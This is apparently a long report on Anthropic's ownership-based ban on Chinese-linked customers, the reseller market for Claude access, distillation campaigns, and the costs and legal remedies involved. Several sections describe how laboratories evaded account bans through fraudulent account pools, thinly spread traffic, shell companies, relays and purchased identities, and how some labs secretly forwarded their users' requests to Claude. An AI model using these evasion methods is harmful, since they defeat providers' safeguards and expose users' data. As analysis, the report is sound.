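A joint venture with 49% Chinese ownership is a harder case. Anthropic would normally accept it because the Chinese stake is not a majority. But the ban covers control more broadly, and Anthropic gives majority ownership as one example. If the Chinese partner can appoint the chief executive or veto the budget, Anthropic could reasonably refuse the venture.

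The word "indirectly" also matters. Suppose an investment fund owns the other 51%, and a second Chinese company owns a tenth of that fund. Multiplying along the chain gives:

49% + (51% × 10%) = 54.1%

That exceeds the limit. Indirect stakes can also be judged by control instead of by multiplying percentages. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Dubai holding company, which owns 60% of a start-up, multiplication gives the Chinese company only 36% of the start-up, but its majority stake at each step gives it control. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how it counts such stakes, but the start-up would probably be barred because a Chinese company controls it.

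Anthropic accepts a Western firm that has Chinese engineers but no Chinese ownership. Its ownership rule doesn't consider employees' nationality, and its argument about legal compulsion concerns companies. The engineers still couldn't use Claude from an office in Shanghai, because the country block applies to everyone.

### OpenAI and Google sell in Singapore

OpenAI and Google, by contrast, confirmed in July 2026 that they supply AI services to the Singapore arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times investigation. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The sales are legal because US export controls target particular entities and places rather than the technology itself, according to The News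 International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026).

OpenAI defended accepting customers with Chinese owners or managers. It doesn't sell directly into China, but it accepts these customers in places where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation, according to a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). OpenAI also said that in June it had cut off API users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and told the US government.

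Google said its products are available in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation. It conceded that geographic limits alone are easy to get around.

Whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's policy works better depends on whether a company can monitor a customer well enough to catch copying. If it can, an open account is useful because the company knows who the customer is and can see its traffic in one place. A refused customer that comes back through fake accounts is harder to identify. If the company can't tell copying from ordinary work, an open account gives a competitor cheap, reliable access to the model it wants to copy.

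The closest available comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies is how they treated Alibaba. Anthropic had barred Alibaba since September 2025 but still counted 151 million exchanges from its operators between May and July 2026. OpenAI had Alibaba's Singapore arm as a customer and cut off some Alibaba-linked users. OpenAI hasn't published a matching count, so outsiders can't tell whether it or Anthropic lost more to copying.

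By July 2026, ten months after Anthropic's change, neither OpenAI nor Google had adopted an ownership test. OpenAI instead requires services that give other people direct access to its models to get its approval, under its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November. The rule applies to model routers and gateways, which pass requests on to many companies' models, but doesn't cover an app merely because its features use an OpenAI model, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains. Approved services must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards and investigate suspected misuse.

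OpenAI's rule on routers addresses a problem that ownership tests miss. When a request comes through a router, the AI company's customer of record is the router, which may be a respectable American company. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese developers use routers partly because they automatically hide who sent each request. The rule gives OpenAI leverage over routers that want to stay in business, but much less over transfer stations, which were already breaking the rules and won't apply for approval.

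Neither approach helps with open-weight models such as Meta's Llama series. A company that Meta would refuse can get the files from someone else.

### The market for refused access

People in China can buy access to Claude from resellers called transfer stations. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes an openly advertised trade in which some people collect accounts in bulk, others run the relays, and others resell access in small amounts. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when Anthropic bans one operator's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain. Qian thinks a replacement can be running within hours.

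The usual price is 1 yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is 14 cents, or 86% off. Qian puts the typical discount at 70–90%.

Operators can offer such prices because they split one flat-rate subscription among many users, resell unused or discounted credit, and buy accounts opened with stolen cards. Some also charge for Claude but deliver a cheaper model, and some may keep their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Qian reports that several Chinese developers said the real profit comes from selling this data, but she couldn't verify that relays do it systematically. Some developers also warn that leaked conversations could be used for fraud and blackmail.

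Anthropic later made a similar claim, saying that relay operators often save exchanges without their users' knowledge and that laboratories buy them. It also accuses MiniMax of setting up its own relay through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The relay offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to harvest conversations. That is plausible, though a company could also run such a relay just to make money reselling Claude.

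Claude costs much less in China than in the United States, which is good evidence that accounts are easy to get there despite the ban. If the ban were making Claude scarce, the price should be higher there. The size of the discount is less informative, because card fraud and shared subscriptions would lower the price with or without a ban.

Buyers also don't always get the model they pay for. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 relays and found widespread swapping of models, Qian reports. Access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, while Google's own service scored almost 84%. A programmer who gets the wrong model loses a little time, but a laboratory might train on a million answers from a model weaker than its own, so it has to check what it buys.

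Estimates of the market's size are rough. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing's university district where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and similar services. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports tens of thousands of resellers nationally, but it took the figure from a South Korean newspaper's summary of The Information, so it's best read only as a sign that there are many. Qian points out that Singapore led the world in Claude use per head in April 2026. Relays probably account for some of that use, as do the many companies with regional headquarters there.

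Most of the buyers aren't AI laboratories. Qian lists professors, students, hobbyists and programmers. Anthropic found a Chinese studio that used Claude to run fake dating profiles, sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks and relied on resellers for access. In one 30-day sweep, Anthropic also found roughly 35 research efforts linked to hostile states' institutions, and most of these efforts were ordinary civilian science.

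The Chinese government does little to stop this. Transfer stations are illegal in China because they offer AI services without registering, but Qian says the small ones usually go unpunished.

### How laboratories come back after a ban

Large companies have used the same routes, along with more formal ones. Anthropic stepped up its detection in July 2026 after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had kept using Claude through overseas entities and cloud services (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). DT Next reports that resellers have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the US to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon. Bans based on ownership can fail when the seller doesn't know who owns the customer.

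Anthropic's description of Alibaba's campaign shows that banning accounts can achieve little. Alibaba's operators used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned these, they quickly moved to a second pool. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the rival laboratories were apparently sharing suppliers.

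Moonshot spread its traffic much more thinly. In one ten-day period it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. Accounts with so little traffic look like ordinary customers, and most of these appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

### Users who didn't know they were using Claude

Those 300,000 requests were part of the secret forwarding that Anthropic alleges. They came from Moonshot customers who thought they were using Kimi, and the vast majority went to Claude's Opus models. Anthropic says DeepSeek looked for signs that a request came from a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and forwarded only some of those requests to Opus.

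Xiaomi answered its users with its own MiMo models, then replayed the saved sessions through Claude, using more than 1,500 accounts. Most of the replayed traffic began as a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended the trial to attract developers whose sessions it could replay. The timing is some evidence for this, but free trials are common.

The laboratories get good prompts from working programmers for free. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers may also have been getting better answers, for which the laboratories took the credit. If Anthropic is right, some of the people who praised Kimi's or DeepSeek's coding during those weeks were praising Claude's work. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem because they measure only the laboratory's own model.

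The relays also defeated the military purpose of the ownership rule. One user, who Anthropic believes had ties to the Chinese army, asked what they thought was Kimi to study records from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and judge whether one person was behaving abnormally. An IT operator working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry exposed live database credentials. Neither had tried to reach Claude, and presumably neither would have chosen to send such material to an American company.

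Other relayed conversations came through routing services popular in the US and Europe, and included names, email addresses and company data. Anthropic thinks the practice probably breaks privacy laws and the laboratories' own terms.

All of this is based on Anthropic's account. The company can see what reaches its servers but has to infer what users saw, and it says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers.

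### Identity checks and closed lists

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. It asks when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't comply. Qian says she could still use Claude from mainland China without being checked. The checks raise the price of an account, but they have also created a trade in other people's identities. Qian describes agents recruiting people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person, and warns that criminals can reuse their faces and documents for financial fraud.

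Chinese laboratories have apparently not tried to copy the models that the public can't use. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it keeps off general release. Nearly all the distillation traffic it reported went to its Opus models, which are open to almost anyone outside the barred countries. Selling only to a short list of approved customers seems to prevent copying much better than refusing a long list of customers. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic can only report the attempts it noticed. A company that sells only to approved customers also gives up most of its market, far more than it would lose by refusing Chinese-owned customers.

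## What does refusing Chinese-linked customers cost?

Anthropic estimates that its ownership ban cost it a few per cent of its revenue when the ban began. Nobody has estimated the other losses, some of which fall on customers and developers with no link to China. Whether the bans also strengthen Chinese rivals depends on what the refused customers would otherwise have bought.

### Lost sales

In September 2025 an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the effect on revenue would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", as Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported. The company's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was then about $5 billion, up from about $1 billion in January, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic triples valuation to $183B in new $13B funding round* (2025). If "low hundreds of millions" means $100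 million to $300 million a year:

$100 million ÷ $5 billion = 2%

$300 million ÷ $5 billion = 6%

Anthropic was adding roughly $500 million of annualised revenue a month, so it could make up the loss in less than three weeks if the executive's figure is annual. That is a guess, because the executive didn't give a period, and no outsider has checked the figure.

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to The Free Press Journal. He had a reason to stress the loss, because that month the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

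The 2025 estimate may be much too low for 2026. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If the ban still cost 2–6% of sales, that would be about $330 million to $980 million in six months. This assumes that Chinese-linked demand would have grown as fast as everyone else's, but it may have grown more slowly because Chinese models improved a lot. The loss is also reduced by barred customers who came back through transfer stations, which pay Anthropic for at least some of their accounts.

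### What a trillion tokens is worth

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said it had given up several trillion tokens of paid traffic to fight distillation, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. The traffic came from networks Anthropic considers malicious, so it only partly overlaps with the business it lost through the ownership ban.

List prices give a rough conversion into dollars. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, gives the price of Claude Fable 5.1 as $50 per million output tokens. For a trillion of them:

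1 trillion ÷ 1 million × $50 = $50 million

At Fable 5.2's price of $40, it would be $40 million.

The real loss per trillion tokens is almost certainly smaller, because most of the distillation traffic that Anthropic has reported went to its cheaper Opus models. Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (一色 2026, *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも*). Counting input tokens lowers the figure further. With 20,000 input tokens for every 2,000 output tokens, as in the earlier estimate of Alibaba's bill, a trillion tokens would cost about $7 million. On the same assumptions, Alibaba's campaign alone used more than 3 trillion tokens, so Anthropic's "trillions" may well include input.

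Even the $7 million figure assumes list prices, and distillers who share subscriptions or use stolen cards often bring in less. Anthropic also recovers a little of the lost revenue, because since 24 September it has billed for some blocked requests.

Refusing a customer may reduce Anthropic's profit by less than the lost revenue. If its servers are full, it can sell the capacity to someone else. 80,000 Hours makes this argument about chips, noting that Amazon doesn't expect to have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next. If the servers have room, Anthropic loses nearly the full price in profit, because many of its infrastructure costs are fixed while its revenue depends on use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists this mismatch among the risks in the company's prospectus for its stock-market listing.

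### Multinationals with Chinese owners or staff

The executive's estimate presumably covers Chinese groups' subsidiaries abroad, since the ownership rule was meant to close that loophole. It's less likely to cover Western companies with some staff in China, because the older country block already affected them.

Suppose a German manufacturer has 1,000 engineers, 100 of them in Shanghai, and would buy each one a $200-a-month subscription. Refusing the Shanghai office costs Anthropic:

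100 × $200 × 12 = $240,000 a year

But if the manufacturer wants a single coding tool for all its engineers, it may choose a model that works in both countries, and Anthropic then loses $2.4 million. The manufacturer is also worse off, because it either runs two systems or gives up the tool it preferred. Nobody has published a count of such companies, so these losses could be negligible or a large part of the total.

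### Checks and compliance

Anthropic hasn't published what it spends on checking customers. It had more than 300,000 business customers in September 2025, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Checking the ownership of all of them would cost $30 million at an assumed $100 each, well below the low estimate of lost sales. Most customers are probably small and don't get this check. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that customer verification varies by access channel.

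Identity checks will flag some innocent customers, and developers will lose engineering time to measures against distillation. To protect Claude's reasoning, Anthropic now stops new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation around that reasoning on several recent models. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every API account. *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's help page for developers, acknowledges that such editing has legitimate uses. For example, an application that rewrites its own instructions midway through a task may need changes. This burden comes more from fighting distillation than from refusing customers, but it would be smaller if the bans kept distillers out.

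The most disruptive compliance episode came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, which suggests it couldn't quickly separate the customers it was allowed to serve from the rest. The cost to customers of losing the models doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. The department later lifted the restrictions and the models returned, but Anthropic tells investors that a similar shutdown could happen again.

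### Sales that go to other American companies

*Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reports that Anthropic knew it would lose some business to rivals. Ten months later, OpenAI and Google were still supplying the Singapore arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Any money these customers spent on GPT or Gemini instead of Claude is a loss to Anthropic but not to the American industry. Such a switch also suggests that the ban denied them little, since they still got a comparable model.

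OpenAI and Google haven't said how much they gained, and the effect is too small to see in Anthropic's results. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. An annual loss of $200 million would be $50 million a quarter, or 0.3% of that. Anthropic had a weak quarter relative to OpenAI, but thezvi blames unpopular Claude models, a data-retention problem with Fable and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

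### How much of the Chinese market was there to lose?

People who expect few lost sales usually argue that US companies were already largely shut out of China and had little business there to lose. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years' experience at international firms in China, told AFP that the immediate effect of Anthropic's ban "may be modest", partly because the affected groups were already choosing local AI.

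Beijing's response to US chip sales supports his view. In January 2026 the US approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect the domestic chip industry. A government that turns down scarce chips would probably not let American models dominate its market either. So the sales the US gave up were mostly to Chinese companies' foreign offices and to people in China who got around the blocks.

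However, the trade in transfer stations shows that the second group is large. The laboratories also wanted the newest models. Anthropic says when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax wanted training data, so this is better evidence of demand from copiers than from ordinary businesses. Cook may be right about companies that needed a chatbot and wrong about those that wanted the best coding model.

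No one has surveyed where the refused customers went. Some went to OpenAI and Google, some to relays, and the rest presumably to Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. The biggest refused customers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, make their own models.

### Chinese models outside China

Chinese models have gained many users abroad, which critics of the bans could count as a cost. Most of the evidence comes from the model router OpenRouter. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models averaged 11% of its traffic in 2025 and have taken more than 30% every week since 8 February 2026. Among American companies on the service, the Chinese share reached 58% in July, according to 一色.

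Developers used 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they accounted for 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The other three were American and accounted for 19 trillion. The remaining 80 trillion went to lower-ranked models, so each country's full share is higher.

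OpenRouter is a poor sample of the world market because it misses everyone who buys directly from a developer or through a large cloud. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) points out that OpenAI has never ranked first there, probably because its customers use its own API. Router users are also more likely than most to switch models over price.

Token counts also don't measure revenue, because prices differ. Chinese open-weight models cost 60–90% less than the leading American ones, according to an OpenRouter employee cited by The Decoder. At those discounts, 111 trillion Chinese tokens would bring in the same revenue as 11 to 44 trillion American ones. The American models' 19 trillion falls inside that range, so the two groups may have earned similar amounts. The comparison is crude, since the American models in the top nine may also be cheap.

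The bans mostly didn't cause the shift to Chinese models, since American companies could buy Claude throughout. Lindy, a start-up that makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says the switch saves millions. JDN dates the Chinese lead on OpenRouter to about 19 March 2026, six months after Anthropic's ownership rule, and attributes it to a run of new models that perform well for their price. Free models account for only about 10% of the traffic, so they don't explain the lead.

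The price gap is large even between models of similar quality. In August, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 1,599 on a ranking of coding ability and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1,597. A million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost $5.80 on GLM-5.2 and $30 on Claude Opus 4.8.

Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, used a Chinese model for another reason. It needed weights that it could modify, which closed American models don't offer. After Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026, a developer found an identifier for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in its API traffic, and Cursor admitted that it had built on the Chinese model. It used the same base for the next version and put 85% of the computing power into further training. Any effect on the adoption of Chinese models here comes from American companies keeping their weights private, which they would have done with or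 without a ban on Chinese customers.

### Does refusal build up Chinese rivals?

The AFP report that quotes Cook credits the absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products from China with "spurring the growth of homegrown AI models". The argument is that a Chinese company that can't buy Claude buys Kimi or Qwen instead. The developer spends the money on chips and researchers, and learns from the customer's requests what its model gets wrong. The improved model then wins customers elsewhere.

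Anthropic's ban probably diverted little money to Chinese developers. If the whole $200 million a year had gone to Chinese models at prices 60–90% lower, several developers would have shared $20–80 million a year, far less than the $2 billion that Moonshot alone raised in May. Much of the $200 million probably went to OpenAI, Google or the relays instead.

Chinese developers' revenue is growing quickly from a low base. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. A newsletter that bogorad reposted, which is a weak source, claims that Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026 while call volumes rose 400%. If both figures are right and cover the same sales, Zhipu's API revenue grew to about nine times its earlier level (1.83 × 5). The newsletter also claims that Kimi K2.5 earned more in about 20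 days than Moonshot did in all of 2025. It attributes the boom to AI agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots. Agents also raised Anthropic's sales during this period, so Chinese growth alone doesn't show that the bans helped.

The usage data that Chinese developers gain may matter more than the revenue that US companies lose. If Alibaba's programmers can't use Claude, they will use Qwen, and complaints from thousands of skilled colleagues would help Qwen's developers improve its coding. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and the volume of traffic through the relays suggests that many Chinese programmers never stopped using Claude.

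Use of Chinese models abroad gives their developers less data than the OpenRouter figures suggest. An American company that hosts an open-weight model doesn't need to send its customers' requests to the developer. Ollama, which sells access to Kimi K3, advertises that it runs the model in the US and Europe and keeps no data. Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, gets no data from those customers and may earn nothing from them.

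A larger cost could be the loss of customers in other countries who decide that American suppliers are unreliable. After the June restrictions, Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) argued that limits on access could damage the whole industry's finances, because the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on global adoption of their best models. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers may gradually move to homegrown models, though he thinks Europe has no real alternative. The French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, had only 0.6% of OpenRouter's traffic over the year, by JDN's count. A European company that stops using American models is therefore quite likely to switch to Chinese ones.

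There is no sign yet that many customers have left. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the quarter after the June shutdown, although growth that fast could hide many departures.

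## Can terms of service stop a rival from training on a model's outputs?

A US developer can forbid customers by contract from training rival models on its models' outputs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) all do this. The clauses give these companies clear grounds to close an account, but they are a poor way to win damages or a court order against a laboratory in China. They probably do more to restrain American companies and universities, which have more reason to obey them.

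### What the clauses forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that use Claude through the API, and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals who use ChatGPT. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover developers and business customers. Meta has been more permissive. Its 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 dropped an earlier ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other language models.

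| Company | What the terms forbid | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
| OpenAI | Using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | For businesses, private classifiers and fine-tuning of OpenAI's own models |
| Google | Using Gemini to "develop models that compete with the Services" | Models that don't compete |
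| SpaceXSI | Using output to "train any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems" | Training that a signed order permits |
| Meta (Llama 3.1) | No general ban on training | Training other models, if their names begin with "Llama" |

Most of these bans depend on the word "compete", which the terms leave vague. A hospital that trains a small model to sort patients' letters isn't competing with Anthropic. A start-up that trains a coding assistant on Claude's answers probably is. It's less clear whether a university that publishes a capable free model is competing, since it doesn't charge for the model, but some people may use it instead of Claude.

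OpenAI's terms are the most specific about what a business may do. The May 2025 version of its services agreement lets customers train models that "categorize, classify, or organize data", provided they don't distribute them. It also lets them use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's models through its paid service. A customer can therefore train a smaller GPT model on examples written by a larger one, as long as the smaller model stays on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI updated the agreement on 1 December 2025, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to terms. OpenAI's education terms include the same ban on competing models.

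SpaceXSI has the strictest terms. Customers need permission to train even a spam filter on Grok's answers. xAI's *Terms of Service* for consumers, since replaced, banned "distilling" by name but otherwise ruled out only competing models. xAI (2025) also forbade using an open-weight model's outputs to train other general-purpose models, a rule it can't enforce by closing an account. Google has instead loosened its terms. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) banned customers from developing any machine-learning models with its services, but the ban now covers only competing models.

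The clauses have a gap for text obtained second-hand. OpenAI's services agreement defines output as the response to a customer's own input, so a developer who trains on other people's published ChatGPT conversations may not be breaking it. Anthropic's ban applies to customers who access Claude for a forbidden purpose. If SenseTime bought Claude transcripts from data vendors, as Anthropic says, a vendor with an account would be in breach, but SenseTime may have had no contract to break. Anthropic could claim that SenseTime induced the vendor's breach, but it would have to prove that SenseTime knew about the contract.

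### Suing for breach of contract

California law governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts with customers outside Europe. To win a breach-of-contract claim, either company would have to prove that a contract existed, that it met its own obligations, that the customer broke the terms, and that the breach caused a loss.

It would be hard to prove who the customer was, because rival laboratories use false names and resellers known as transfer stations. Anthropic says it matched some accounts to DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff, which might persuade an arbitrator. But Anthropic would have to show the other side how it made the match, which would help the next campaign avoid detection.

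Proving the loss would be even harder. If Anthropic pointed to the start-up Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek, it would have to show that Lindy left because DeepSeek had copied Claude. DeepSeek's own engineering and low prices are obvious alternative explanations. Outside estimates of what distillation contributes also vary so widely that an arbitrator would have trouble estimating the loss.

Anthropic's own contract also limits what it can recover. The terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a laboratory spends $7.5 million, the rough output bill for Alibaba's campaign at list prices, through 5,000 accounts:

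$7.5 million ÷ 5,000 = $1,500 per account

If an arbitrator treated the accounts as one customer, the cap would be $7.5 million. Losing would then at most double the price of the data, before legal costs. OpenAI is better protected. The May 2025 agreement allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the usage restrictions, and its cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct. OpenAI's consumer terms limit only OpenAI's liability.

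Anthropic could recover more than the cap if it proved fraud. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, although it can for an ordinary breach. A laboratory that lied about its identity could be liable for fraud as well as breach, and California allows punitive damages for fraud. If the laboratory had bought the answers under its own name and then trained on them, it might pay very little.

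The defendant could also argue that federal copyright law overrides the clause. Copyright law overrides some state-law claims that try to control copying, and American courts disagree about when it overrides contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence against a man who had copied telephone listings that copyright didn't protect, which is close to what Anthropic would ask for. But in 2022 another appeals court threw out the lyrics site Genius's contract claim against Google, and in 2024 a California judge rejected an attempt by X, formerly Twitter, to stop a company from scraping its posts. Anthropic could distinguish X's case because anyone could read those posts, whereas Claude's answers go only to the customer who requested them.

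California also voids contracts that restrain people from engaging in a lawful business, but for contracts between companies, courts ask whether the restraint is reasonable. Anthropic's clause bans using Claude to help build a competing product, which looks easier to defend than a ban on competing at all.

A court could order a lab to stop using the data, and both Anthropic and OpenAI keep the right to seek such orders outside arbitration. But an order would do little about a model like Kimi K3, because thousands of people have already downloaded its weights and nobody can recall them.

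The companies' right to suspend accounts is therefore more useful in practice. Anthropic can suspend a customer when it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. OpenAI can suspend without notice where necessary, keep the offending content, and share information about it to protect itself or others. The companies can do all of this without going to court, but it does little lasting damage to a distiller that has a few thousand more accounts ready.

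### Copyright and trade secrets

A copyright claim would not depend on who signed the contract, because copyright binds everyone. The company would have to own a copyright in the text and show that the laboratory copied it. If the company had registered the work in time, it could claim up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement.

But Claude's answers probably have no copyright to infringe. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted. If anyone contributed enough to count as the author, it is most likely the user who wrote the prompt. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI also assign any rights they have in outputs to the customer. Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms, so a distiller might never receive the rights, but this helps Anthropic only if it had rights to assign.

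A copyright claim would be no more likely to succeed in China. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture, but it named the user as the author. If a court applied that reasoning to text, the copyright in Claude's answers to DeepSeek's prompts could belong to DeepSeek.

Trade-secret law is more promising. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company has to show that the information was secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, that the secrecy had economic value, and that the defendant got the information by improper means. Improper means include misrepresentation, such as using a false identity, but not reverse engineering. The defendant would also argue that answers sold to millions of customers aren't secret.

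In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website where anyone could look up one at a time. A federal appeals court held that the database could still be a trade secret even though each quote was public. A US laboratory could make the same argument about its model, since it sells individual answers but not the model's general ability. The analogy is imperfect because a distiller copies no database, and the student model may learn only part of what the teacher can do. Hidden reasoning traces are a stronger candidate for trade secret protection, since the companies deliberately withhold them.

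The remedies are better than those for breach of contract. A winning plaintiff can recover its own losses and the defendant's gains, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. The Act can also reach foreign conduct if some act that furthered the theft took place in the US. In 2024 an appeals court let Motorola recover profits from worldwide sales by Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, because Hytera had marketed the products in the US. But Hytera had hired Motorola engineers who took thousands of internal documents, and a company can distill a model without taking any.

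The Act also applies to anyone who uses a secret knowing that someone else obtained it improperly. In theory, Anthropic could therefore sue American companies that host or build on Kimi K3, without relying on its terms of service or a Chinese court. But it would have to show that the model's weights contain its secrets, and suing start-ups that might become its customers would be unpopular.

### Computer-fraud law and fake accounts

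The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, lets a company sue someone who gets into its computers without authorisation, if the loss is at least $5,000 in a year. Breaking terms of service doesn't normally count as unauthorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who took money to look up a number plate hadn't broken the Act, because his job gave him access to the database, even though he misused that access.

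Evading a ban is legally different from only breaking terms of service. Facebook sent the company Power Ventures a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet addresses, but Power switched addresses and carried on. An appeals court decided in 2016 that Power had broken the law by continuing after the letter. Alibaba's switch to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic's bans looks similar, if Anthropic can prove that Alibaba knew it was unwelcome. A formal letter to each accused laboratory would strengthen the claim and cost almost nothing.

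The damages would be modest because the Act mainly compensates companies for investigating the incident and repairing the damage. A wire-fraud prosecution would threaten individual engineers with prison, but only the government can bring one, and China has no extradition treaty with the United States. The main effect of an indictment would be to stop the people it names from travelling abroad.

The companies also have the most support for action against fake accounts. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Fedasiuk argues that Washington should punish industrial-scale fraud and leave distillation alone. He thinks a ban on distillation couldn't work, since any legitimate customer can rearrange answers into training data. The sanctions he favours would not require a company to win a lawsuit.

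### Collecting from a laboratory in China

An American arbitration award is easier to enforce in China than an American court judgment. Both countries belong to the New York Convention, which requires courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. They have no equivalent treaty for judgments, although some Chinese courts have recognised American ones. So Anthropic's clause, which sends disputes to an arbitrator in San Francisco, is more useful against a Chinese rival than SpaceXSI's, which sends them to courts in Wichita County, Texas.

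Chinese courts can still refuse to enforce an arbitration award if it conflicts with public policy or if the losing party never agreed to arbitrate. A laboratory that signed up under another identity would argue that it never agreed. Beijing's flat denial of the accusations could also discourage a Chinese judge from making a laboratory pay.

An arbitration award is easier to enforce against a laboratory with property abroad. Alibaba has a Singapore subsidiary, and Singapore also enforces awards under the Convention, so an award against Alibaba could matter more than one against a young company whose money and staff are all in Beijing. But a subsidiary isn't automatically liable for its parent's debts, so Anthropic would need to find assets that belong to the company named in the award.

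Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax the day after it accused them (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, 2026). In mid-November, a student article, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), still described distillation as not explicitly illegal under American law. The claims above therefore appear to be untested against a Chinese lab, but arbitration is private, so a case could begin and end without outsiders knowing.

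### The charge of hypocrisy

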